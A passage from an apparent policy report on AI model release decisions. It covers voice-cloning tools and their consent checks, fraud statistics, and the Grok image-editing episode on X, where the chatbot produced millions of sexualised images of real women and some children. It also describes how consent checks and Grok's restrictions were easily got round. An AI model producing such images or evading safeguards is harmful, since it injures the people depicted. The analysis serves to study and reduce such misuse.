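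That conclusion holds only if the new model is no better, cheaper or easier to use for abuse than what is already available, and abusers can find the alternatives. Capable video models did not meet the first condition. Open image models had been widely available since 2022, yet the IWF found 13 AI abuse videos in 2024 and thousands in 2025. Someone reasoning from existing image tools would have missed most of what the video models added.

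The argument that others will release similar models anyway also lets each company avoid responsibility. Suppose ten companies each release an equally good model within a month. Any one of them can truthfully say that withholding its model would have changed nothing, because nine others were available, yet together they caused all of the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's question for a researcher, what the whole field should do, is a better guide here than the difference one company's release makes. The question is less useful when one of the ten won't cooperate, which is a realistic worry with models coming from many countries.

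Kapoor and colleagues did not present their procedure as a complete rule for release. It provides no way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits or to account for what is lost by withholding it, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers. They also thought that reducing NCII would require developers, social networks and sites such as Civitai to act together, which the procedure cannot bring about.

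### Whether friction works

Kamachee and colleagues reject the claim that restraint is useless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They argue that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill, and each extra obstacle makes some of them give up. Safeguards can also keep abusive tools out of the mainstream and make it legally easier to single out people who deliberately break them.

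Their main evidence comes from online piracy. They cite a 2023 review by Michael Smith, which concluded that legal sales rise by 11–14% when search engines remove links to pirated films and music. Another study found that when search engines only ranked pirate sites lower, many users shifted towards legal sources, even though they could still have found the pirated copies.

The analogy holds best for casual users, such as the curious perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed. They resemble someone who clicks on the first free copy of a film, and the same small inconveniences would probably put them off.

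In other respects, NCII differs from piracy. A frustrated pirate can buy the film, and the 11–14% figure measures those purchases, not the fall in piracy. It gives no estimate for abuse. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no legal version to buy. He might drop the idea, which would make friction more effective than it is against piracy, or he might search harder because nothing else will satisfy him. The evidence doesn't show which is more common.

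Friction is also less effective because one skilled person can get past the obstacles for thousands of others. Film pirates do much the same, but a pirate site has to keep adding new films, whereas a single working model can make pictures of anyone.

The piracy studies also tested one kind of friction, making things harder to find. Their results support action by search engines, app stores, payment companies and model-sharing sites much more directly than they support unlearning or data filtering. The closest evidence on those two methods is the ambiguous case of Stable Diffusion 2.x.

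A developer's safeguards should therefore matter most in the first open model that can do something new. Once an unprotected model of similar quality is available, a careful release mainly avoids making matters worse, and the sites that distribute the unprotected model's variants have more influence over what happens next. Wan 2.x was that first model for video, but it won't be the best open video model for long, and people who want better results will have to switch to a newer one, as they did from Stable Diffusion 1.x to SDXL.

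## Voice cloning: one model withheld, others sold to anyone

In late 2022, shortly after opening DALL-E 2 to everyone, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that could copy a person's voice from 15 seconds of audio, but kept the copying function from the public. In January 2023 a start-up called ElevenLabs began offering much the same function free to anonymous users, and several other companies sold it. Voice cloning is therefore a good case for studying what one developer's restraint achieves when its competitors release similar tools.

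### What OpenAI built and whom it let in

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. The model produces speech by removing random noise step by step, much as image generators do. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) stresses that the company does no extra training for each speaker. Copying a stranger's voice therefore takes no more work than copying a hired actor's.

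OpenAI still used the model in products that did not let users clone voices. In September 2023 it began using Voice Engine for the spoken version of ChatGPT, and in November it started selling developers a service that read text aloud in six preset voices. Professional actors supplied the recordings.

Late in 2023 OpenAI gave a small group of partners the voice-copying function, and on 29 March 2024 it described the results in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs for children. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated speakers' videos into other languages in their own voices. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered natural-sounding voices to people who cannot speak. At the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode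 Island, doctors used the sound from a video made for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

Only HeyGen and the doctors clearly needed to copy a particular person's voice. The other three wanted a wider range of voices or languages, which a developer could also provide by recording more actors.

The partners had to obtain explicit and informed consent from each original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right. They also could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. This was probably the most protective condition, because it meant very few people could copy a voice. OpenAI monitored use and added a watermark, a hidden signal that let it trace a recording back to the model.

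OpenAI also used the preview to recommend phasing out voice authentication, in which customers prove who they are by speaking, for bank accounts and other sensitive information. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) still describes such systems as widely used to secure financial accounts.

Other large companies also withheld models. Meta published a paper on its speech model Voicebox in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft's developers considered VALL-E 2, which can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, too dangerous to release publicly, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024).

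### What OpenAI sells in 2026

OpenAI said in 2024 that any wide release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to prevent copies of prominent people's voices. It now sells voice copying, though not to everyone. According to its developer documentation, any customer of its developer service can also create a new voice by describing it in words, such as a calm adult voice with a medium pitch. The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person.

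OpenAI lets only eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team, copy a voice from a recording. An organisation can make at most 20 voices, each from a sample of no more than 60 seconds. The speaker must also record a fixed sentence, in one of 16 languages, saying that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it. The service rejects the consent recording if the wording differs at all, and rejects the sample if the two voices do not match.

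OpenAI markets the feature to organisations that want a distinctive brand voice for customer service, and the terms suit them better than they suit a clinic. Patients who have already lost their speech have the best reason to want a copy of their own voice, but they cannot read the consent sentence aloud. Applied strictly, the procedure would exclude the patient whose voice the doctors recovered from an old video, unless OpenAI made an exception for her hospital.

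### ElevenLabs: open first, safeguards afterwards

ElevenLabs developed its technology to dub films, audiobooks and games into other languages while preserving the speaker's voice and emotion. When it opened a test version in January 2023, it did not ask users for identification or payment. Within days, people were posting fake recordings of celebrities. The actress Emma Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf* in one, and Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton seemed to recite the same transphobic text in others. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) linked the clips to an anonymous forum.

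On 30 January the company acknowledged an increasing number of misuse cases and asked Twitter users for ideas. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* lists the options the company was considering: requiring payment details or an identity document, asking for a sample of the speaker reading a prompted text, or abolishing the self-service tool and checking every request by hand. One of its first steps was to limit cloning to people who gave payment information, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023).

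Requiring payment details was the mildest of these measures. It barely inconveniences honest customers and may help investigators find dishonest ones, but it does not show whether the person in the recording agreed. The prompted sample would have addressed that. ElevenLabs was also choosing its measures during a scandal, with users already attached to the product, whereas OpenAI could work out its conditions with a handful of partners.

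A year later, in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Michigan Public reported that the caller had used ElevenLabs' software. In February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. The political consultant who admitted to organising the calls received a $6 million fine, according to NBC Miami. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

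The fine and the ruling were aimed at people who make calls and placed no duty on the company whose software had produced the voice. ElevenLabs did block some politicians' voices, but not others. In spring 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, tried to copy eight politicians' voices with six publicly available tools. CCDH's *Attack of the Clones* (2024) reports that 80% of the tests produced dangerous clips. ElevenLabs refused to copy the five American and British politicians but copied the three from continental Europe, including the French president.

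### Six products tested in 2025

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested whether a customer could clone an ordinary person's voice. Its researchers tried to copy a staff member's voice from existing recordings, using products from six companies. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent questions, which not all the companies answered. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that four of the six did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

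Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Each asked the user only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers easily got round this. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, and NBC Miami called that safeguard "somewhat effective".

The researchers also recorded how much each company learned about its customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript needed only a name and an email address, as Claburn reported for the technology site The Register. Those four made clones for free, while ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1. Descript therefore knew very little about the person requesting a clone, though it had the best check on the speaker.

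The Consumer Reports test showed that a person with no technical skill could openly copy someone else's voice from a recording, for a few dollars at most, a year after OpenAI had declined to sell the same function. It does not show that two-thirds of all cloning services had no real check, because Consumer Reports tested only six companies and chose them to represent different approaches.

Biometric Update's *Voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* lists three other measures ElevenLabs had in place: customer screening, a voice test and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. None of these stopped Consumer Reports from cloning the voice of its staff member, who was not a public figure.

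Pressure on the companies has since come mostly from consumer groups. In Consumer Reports' petition, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, signers asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals, among other things. The rule that the FTC finalised in 2024 covers people who pose as businesses or government agencies, so it does not cover a caller who poses as somebody's grandson. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state regulators to investigate Speechify for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Meanwhile the market has grown, and xAI now offers its customers voice copies made from a clip of up to two minutes.

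### VibeVoice: an open release withdrawn after 11 days

A company that sells voice cloning as a hosted service can add checks later. Microsoft gave up much of that ability when it published its speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, about a year after the news that it was withholding VALL-E 2. VibeVoice could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, which is useful for podcasts, and Microsoft presented it as a research tool.

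On 5 September Microsoft reported that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It removed the code for generating speech, according to the log in *VibeVoice* (2025). According to an earlier wording, preserved in a copy of the log from Microsoft (2025), the company had disabled the project page until it was confident about the model's use. Microsoft did not say what people had done or how often, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the misuse was or tell which safeguard was missing.

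The model remained available after the withdrawal. Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of a smaller version in 2026, although the company had disabled the online demonstration. In August 2026 a larger VibeVoice model was also available to download, with instructions for cloning a voice from a recording. Taking down the code probably made the model temporarily less convenient for beginners.

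Microsoft changed its approach for the next version, a faster speech model that it published in December 2025 with a fixed set of voices. These were in a form that users could not simply replace with their own recordings. Microsoft said it did this partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and told people who wanted other voices to contact its staff. This was roughly the arrangement that OpenAI adopted in 2023, with preset voices for everyone and copying on request. But Microsoft published the model's weights, so the protection depends on how hard it is to alter the voices in a downloaded copy.

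### How consent checks work and where they fail

A tick box records a promise that may help the company in a later dispute, but it does not stop a user who is willing to lie.

Some services require a spoken statement as evidence of consent. The service provides a sentence, the user supplies a recording of the speaker reading it, and speech recognition software checks the words. Hardly anybody says such a sentence in an interview or a holiday video, so a clip from social media will not pass. Consumer Reports recommends a unique statement, which gives an impostor less time to prepare than the single published sentence that OpenAI uses for every speaker of a language. OpenAI has partly made up for this by choosing its customers. But any such check, including Descript's, protects speakers less when a competitor will produce speech in the same voice without asking for consent.

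Voice matching then compares the statement with the sample, to prevent a user from reading the sentence in their own voice and uploading somebody else's. A speaker recognition model converts each recording into a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the software calculates how similar the two lists are:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and lower otherwise. The company accepts the pair if the similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. Engineers often report the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. Of the 11 models Tang and Groh tested, four had a rate below 2% and another had 12%.

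A model with a low error rate may still fail to recognise a cloned voice. Tang and Groh expect a bank's system trained in the usual way would probably accept clones as the customer. This is the reason for OpenAI's advice to banks, and it applies equally to consent checks that rely on matching. A match also does not show whether the speaker understood what the clone would be used for. OpenAI's customers can use one consent recording for several voices, and the speaker does not approve the sentences those voices later speak.

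A list of blocked voices uses the same comparison, but rejects a sample that is too close to a well-known person's voice. It protects only the people on the list, as the case of the three continental politicians showed. To add everyone else, a company would have to collect recordings of people who have never used its product, which would create a new danger. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If each comparison wrongly matched one time in 1,000 and the errors were independent, a list of 300 people would block about 26% of innocent requests. To reduce these errors, the company would have to require a closer match, and would then miss more real copies.

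There is evidence that voice comparisons are less reliable when the voice is a copy. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) examined software that tries to name the professional actor behind a clone. When the actor was in its database, the software picked the wrong person in 12–19% of cases. When the actor was not, it attributed roughly half of the clones to someone who was. It also matched 12–17% of invented voices, which copied nobody, to a real actor. Some very close copies scored below a threshold that the researchers had set with real recordings. Blocking a voice is a somewhat different task from naming its owner, but a blocklist is likely to make similar mistakes, blocking some voices that aren't on the list and missing some copies of voices that are.

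Watermarks and payment records are used only after something has gone wrong. A watermark can help show which service produced a recording, if the service adds one and somebody checks for it, but it does not help a grandmother during a fraudulent phone call. Payment records can lead the police to a customer, unless the customer paid with someone else's card. Both may deter a person who expects to be found, such as a pupil imitating a teacher, more than a criminal gang working from another country.

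According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Consumer Reports has also suggested that companies have staff supervise voice cloning instead of letting customers do it on their own. This resembles the manual review that ElevenLabs considered and OpenAI's rule that customers must apply for access. Staff supervision is expensive and slow, but it probably prevents more misuse than any of the automatic checks, because someone who wants to deceive a relative quickly is unlikely to go through a sales team.

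### Whether listeners can tell

Tang and Groh ran the largest study of whether a clone sounds like the person it copies. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of short recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and a commercial system produced the clones.

| What listeners compared | Judged to be the same person |
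|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of a different speaker | 27% |

A clone therefore fell only ten percentage points short of a genuine second recording. Listeners also rejected genuine recordings 31% of the time, so a relative sounding a little unlike himself on the phone is not good evidence of a fake. Two weaknesses of the study are that the ten most active listeners supplied 30% of all judgments and that listeners did not identify the speaker by name in 78% of trials. People usually match familiar voices better than unfamiliar ones, so a mother might do better with her son's voice, at least when she is calm.

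*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a higher figure from an earlier experiment. Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two studies used different cloning systems and listening tasks, so the gap between 59% and 80% does not mean that clones have become worse.

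Criminals don't always need to clone a voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 clips of scam-call openings to 22 people. Half the clips used ready-made AI voices that weren't copies of a particular person, and half used human speakers reading the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. For six of the eight AI clips, most listeners thought the voice was human, and for five of the eight human clips, most thought it was AI. With so few people and only four voices, the exact figure is imprecise, and it is weak evidence that people are reliably worse than chance. But the listeners were often confident when they were wrong, and they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had.

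*Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners found voice clones of accented speakers less like the originals than clones of speakers with a standard accent. Listeners also found the accented clones easier to understand than the original speech, probably because the software had smoothed the accent away. Impostors may therefore have less success fooling the families of accented speakers, and a patient with a strong accent may get back a voice that is clearer but less like their own.

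### What share of fraud involves cloned voices

In 2023 Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a US Senate panel about a call from someone who seemed to be his son, in tears, saying he had been in a car accident with a pregnant woman and was in jail. Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son rang. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes this as a voice-cloning scam, and it may well have been, but criminals made such calls long before the technology existed, using an actor, a bad line and a parent's panic. Victims usually have no recording to examine, so the official figures on these scams are hard to interpret.

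The best American figures come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted more than a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
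| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Most of the AI-related losses had little to do with copied voices. About 71% came from investment fraud, in which criminals use AI mainly to write thousands of different conversations, though some also fake videos and voices of celebrities. Business email compromise means tricking a company's staff into making a payment. The FBI notes that criminals may clone a manager's voice or have software write the email, but it does not separate the two.

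The closest official figure for voice cloning covers distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, about 0.02% of all reported losses, and the FBI does not say how many of the callers used a clone. If every business payment fraud that mentioned AI had also involved a cloned voice, the share would rise to about 0.17%. The figure for all AI-related complaints is a generous 4.3%, but most of that is unrelated to voice cloning.

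The true share is surely higher, because people who never realise they heard a clone do not mention AI, and many victims report nothing. The FTC has estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. This is more than ten times the reported losses, but the estimate does not measure how many unreported cases involved a clone.

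The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for under-reporting. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the federation's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. The estimate builds on the FBI's data, so it isn't independent evidence that AI fraud is large. The federation's total of $148.2 billion is 7.1 times the FBI's total, and its AI figure is also about 7.1 times the FBI's. The share attributed to AI is therefore almost exactly the FBI's, and the larger number adds no information about how often criminals use AI.

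People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and these scams made up almost a third of all fraud reports (FTC, 2026). The FTC does not say how many involved AI. Criminals posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion and those posing as government agencies took about $920 million, together more than half of the total. Some of the costliest cases begin with a fake security alert from a bank. Customers don't know what the bank's fraud officer sounds like, so the criminal can use a ready-made voice, like those in Bhatti and colleagues' test, instead of copying a real person's. Consent checks on cloning cannot prevent that kind of fraud.

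### Whether withholding Voice Engine reduced fraud

Nobody has shown that withholding Voice Engine reduced misuse, and the effect was probably small. When OpenAI previewed the model in March 2024, ElevenLabs had been open to the public for more than a year. A criminal who could not get Voice Engine could tick a box on another service, and from August 2025 could download a free model and avoid every company's checks. Releasing Voice Engine would therefore have added little marginal risk from someone who only needed a convincing 20-second call.

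The statistics cannot settle the question. The FBI's comparison of complaints from people over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so it offers no baseline. The FTC's totals go back further. If losses nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, they were about $1.2 billion in 2020. Gradient Flow gives $2.7 billion for 2023, the year ElevenLabs launched, so losses rose by about $1.5 billion in the three years to 2023 and about $0.8 billion in the next two. The yearly increase did not grow as cloning became widely available, but many things affect fraud, so this is weak evidence either way.

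A public release of Voice Engine might still have done harm. OpenAI could have put voice copying into ChatGPT, where many people who would never look for a cloning site would have found it. Some of them would have tried it on a colleague or a teacher, with as little thought as the people who told Flynn and colleagues how they had made sexual deepfakes. Fraud statistics don't count that kind of harm, which can be serious for the person imitated even when no money is involved. Withholding the model also kept OpenAI's decision reversible. It could add customers slowly between 2024 and 2026 and could still remove one, whereas Microsoft had no way to take back VibeVoice.

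Withholding the model hurt people with good uses for it, especially patients, and OpenAI has published no figures on how many it turned away. Some of them could presumably buy a copy of their voice from another company, since others sold voice cloning to anyone, including criminals.

One company's refusal to sell voice cloning does little to protect people while others sell it without asking for the speaker's consent. Requiring every seller to get a spoken statement of consent from the speaker would probably do more, because each company that adopted the rule would make it harder to use a cloned voice to fake the statements given to the others. The rule would not bind people who already have an open model, so it would mainly stop amateurs.

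## Grok's image editing: a permissive feature on a social network

ElevenLabs added its first safeguards only after people had abused its voice tool. Three years later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did much the same with images, on a far larger scale. xAI ran its image model on its own servers, so it could have refused any request, as OpenAI did with uploaded faces in DALL-E 2. It also owned X, where its chatbot Grok has a public account. Users could reply to a post, tag Grok and ask it to change the photo, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the same thread.

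### Three weeks from launch to ban

xAI already had looser rules than its competitors. In 2025 it added a "Spicy" mode to its image generator, Grok Imagine, with fewer safety filters on sexual material. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Such a policy protects real people only if the software reliably recognises that they are real.

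xAI seems to have had few staff working on such problems. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk had expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*.

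*Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives a timeline of the misuse. From about 20 December 2025, a growing number of users got Grok to make revealing pictures and then pressed it to go further. On 24 December, Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit images and videos on X, which they could do without the original poster's permission or knowledge. Between 28 and 31 December, asking Grok to undress women and girls became a trend. CCDH, the group that tested voice-cloning tools in 2024, later measured Grok's output. It dates the feature's launch to 29 December, five days after Musk's announcement.

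On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a woman's undressed body superimposed on a SpaceX rocket. Requests then surged. On 2 January French prosecutors promised to investigate, and India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene content. Musk reacted to the affair that day with a laughing emoji. On 3 January he wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

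Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X and xAI on 5 January. The next day Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the pictures. By 7 January users were having Grok edit images of women to show them in swastika bikinis, and one of the women was a Holocaust survivor. Indicator counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's users and features.

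X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (reports differ, perhaps because of time zones). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January (Mahima Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Deutsche Welle, 2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general also announced an investigation, and X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

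### How many images, and of what

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published the New York Times count of images Grok posted on X, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

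The reporters ran 525,000 of the images, all from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models. One identified images containing women, and the other classified those as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, and extrapolated from this to a total of at least 1.8 million over the full nine days.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to just over three million. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his side's appeal was pending in January 2026.

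The third analysis was the earliest. On 2 January, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that some 8,500 users had requested between 25 December and 1 January. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to describe the people in each picture and checked 100 pictures by hand.

| | The New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
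| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 | About 20,000, collected without a content filter |
| What counted | Women, in images a model judged to be sexual | Anyone in a sexual position, in clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Children or very young people | No separate figure | 101 sexualised images | 30 images in minimal attire |

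Much of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, close to the Times's minimum of 1.8 million. Because the two organisations used different data and methods, this rough agreement makes it very unlikely that either figure is badly wrong as a count of revealing or sexual pictures.

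Neither figure is a count of NCII, because the researchers classified finished pictures without establishing whether the people in them had consented. Under the definitions of CCDH and AI Forensics, a holiday photograph would count even if the woman was already wearing a bikini and had only asked Grok to change the background. By 9 January, Indicator had noted that a sizeable part of what it could see on X came from adult content creators asking Grok to undress their own pictures, and some of these creators were AI-generated. Most of the images also do not show nudity, so lawyers in some countries would not call them intimate images even if the woman had objected.

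Other evidence suggests that lack of consent was common. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures include people who were only asking Grok a question, and the original poster isn't always the person in the photograph. Still, the 97.5% would be hard to explain if most image requests had come from people editing their own pictures. Fontana and colleagues, who read whole conversations, also could not determine whether there was consent in individual cases. The number of non-consensual pictures is therefore unknown, though it is probably very large.

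### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X (4.62 million divided by 20,000), which gives the widely quoted estimate of about 23,000. A count this small can vary noticeably by chance from one sample to another. Its standard deviation is roughly its square root, here about 10, so the 95% interval is 101 ± 1.96 × 10, or about 81 to 121 images in the sample and roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The same calculation for the three million sexualised images of all kinds gives a margin of only about ±30,000, or 1%.

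The interval around CCDH's estimate covers only sampling error, not mistakes in classifying the images. CCDH used AI to help with the classification, and neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among the 20,000 from AI Forensics, which would scale up to about 7,000. That collection ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and wasn't a random sample, so it doesn't refute CCDH's estimate. But the gap between the two estimates suggests that the choice of method adds more uncertainty than random sampling does. AI Forensics' other figure, 2%, covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing, so it is not a rate of sexualised images.

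Vergnolle writes that users made at least 23,000 CSAM images with Grok. This treats the middle of CCDH's range as its minimum and substitutes a legal category, CSAM, for CCDH's own, which includes swimwear. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). CCDH's count doesn't directly contradict him, because his statement was about nakedness. The Internet Watch Foundation, however, said that people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

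### What the social network added

Nudification sites and open models could already make the kind of sexualized images that Grok made. Lawfare points out that researchers had long assumed such images would come mainly from open models and circulate in hidden or encrypted groups. A developer that compared Grok's model with the existing ones would have found little marginal risk.

Building the image editor into a social network was new. To use a nudification app, a man had to find it, save a woman's photograph and upload it. On X, her photograph was already there, the editor was free until 8 January, and he only had to type a reply. Grok then posted the result publicly under her post, where she, her followers and strangers reading the thread could see it. Many of those strangers saw that the request had worked and joined in.

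Musk, who owns the network, helped to advertise the feature by sharing his bikini picture. Editing had been available for up to a week by then, so the count of 311,762 images for the earlier nine days already covers some days when people could use it. The fourteenfold increase therefore came more from people hearing about the feature than from its launch. It is unclear how much of the increase came from Musk's posts, since the trend had been growing since 28 December.

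Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, while the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Oh's figure is probably too low. Sexualised images made up 85% of those in the analysis, which implies about 7,900 images of every kind an hour, but the Times count works out at about 20,000 an hour over the nine days. Many of the Grok images were bikini pictures, while the specialised sites produced more explicit ones, so the harm per image was probably lower on X, even though many more people saw the pictures.

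Public replies also made it possible to count the abuse and hard for X to ignore it. In a Telegram group that shared sexual deepfakes made with Grok, one member complained that people using it openly under women's posts would ruin it for those who used it in private.

### What each restriction achieved

Limiting the feature to paying subscribers significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, who give no figure. Most X users do not pay, so the limit also stopped many harmless edits. Subscribers could still have Grok undress people in images. The argument for the limit was that X could trace subscribers through their payment details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that false details and temporary cards are easy to get, and that tracing an offender does not prevent the image from being made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother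 of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid subscriptions. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

X's announcement of 14 January had two parts, which some early reports merged but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* separates. X stopped all users worldwide, paying or not, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where that is illegal. The worldwide ban protected private individuals more than celebrities, because a model may be able to draw celebrities without a photograph.

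The ban on edits mostly worked on X itself. In the following week Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get round the ban. X was slow to remove the existing pictures. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that some image files stayed online even after the posts were taken down.

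None of these measures initially covered Grok's own app and website, where people could make images in private. On 15 January reporters at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found that both still produced photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. Outsiders could see and count the images on X, but nobody has published a comparable count for the app, so the fall in images on X does not show how much of the abuse moved to the app.

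By June, Wired had looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a US congresswoman, none of whom had consented. The site keeps users' creations private by default and hides when they were made, so the public ones don't show how common such images are or, in most cases, how recent they are. When Wired tried similar requests on other companies' chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Google's Gemini refused one request and fulfilled another. xAI did not reply to Wired, but the images Wired had found soon disappeared from the site.

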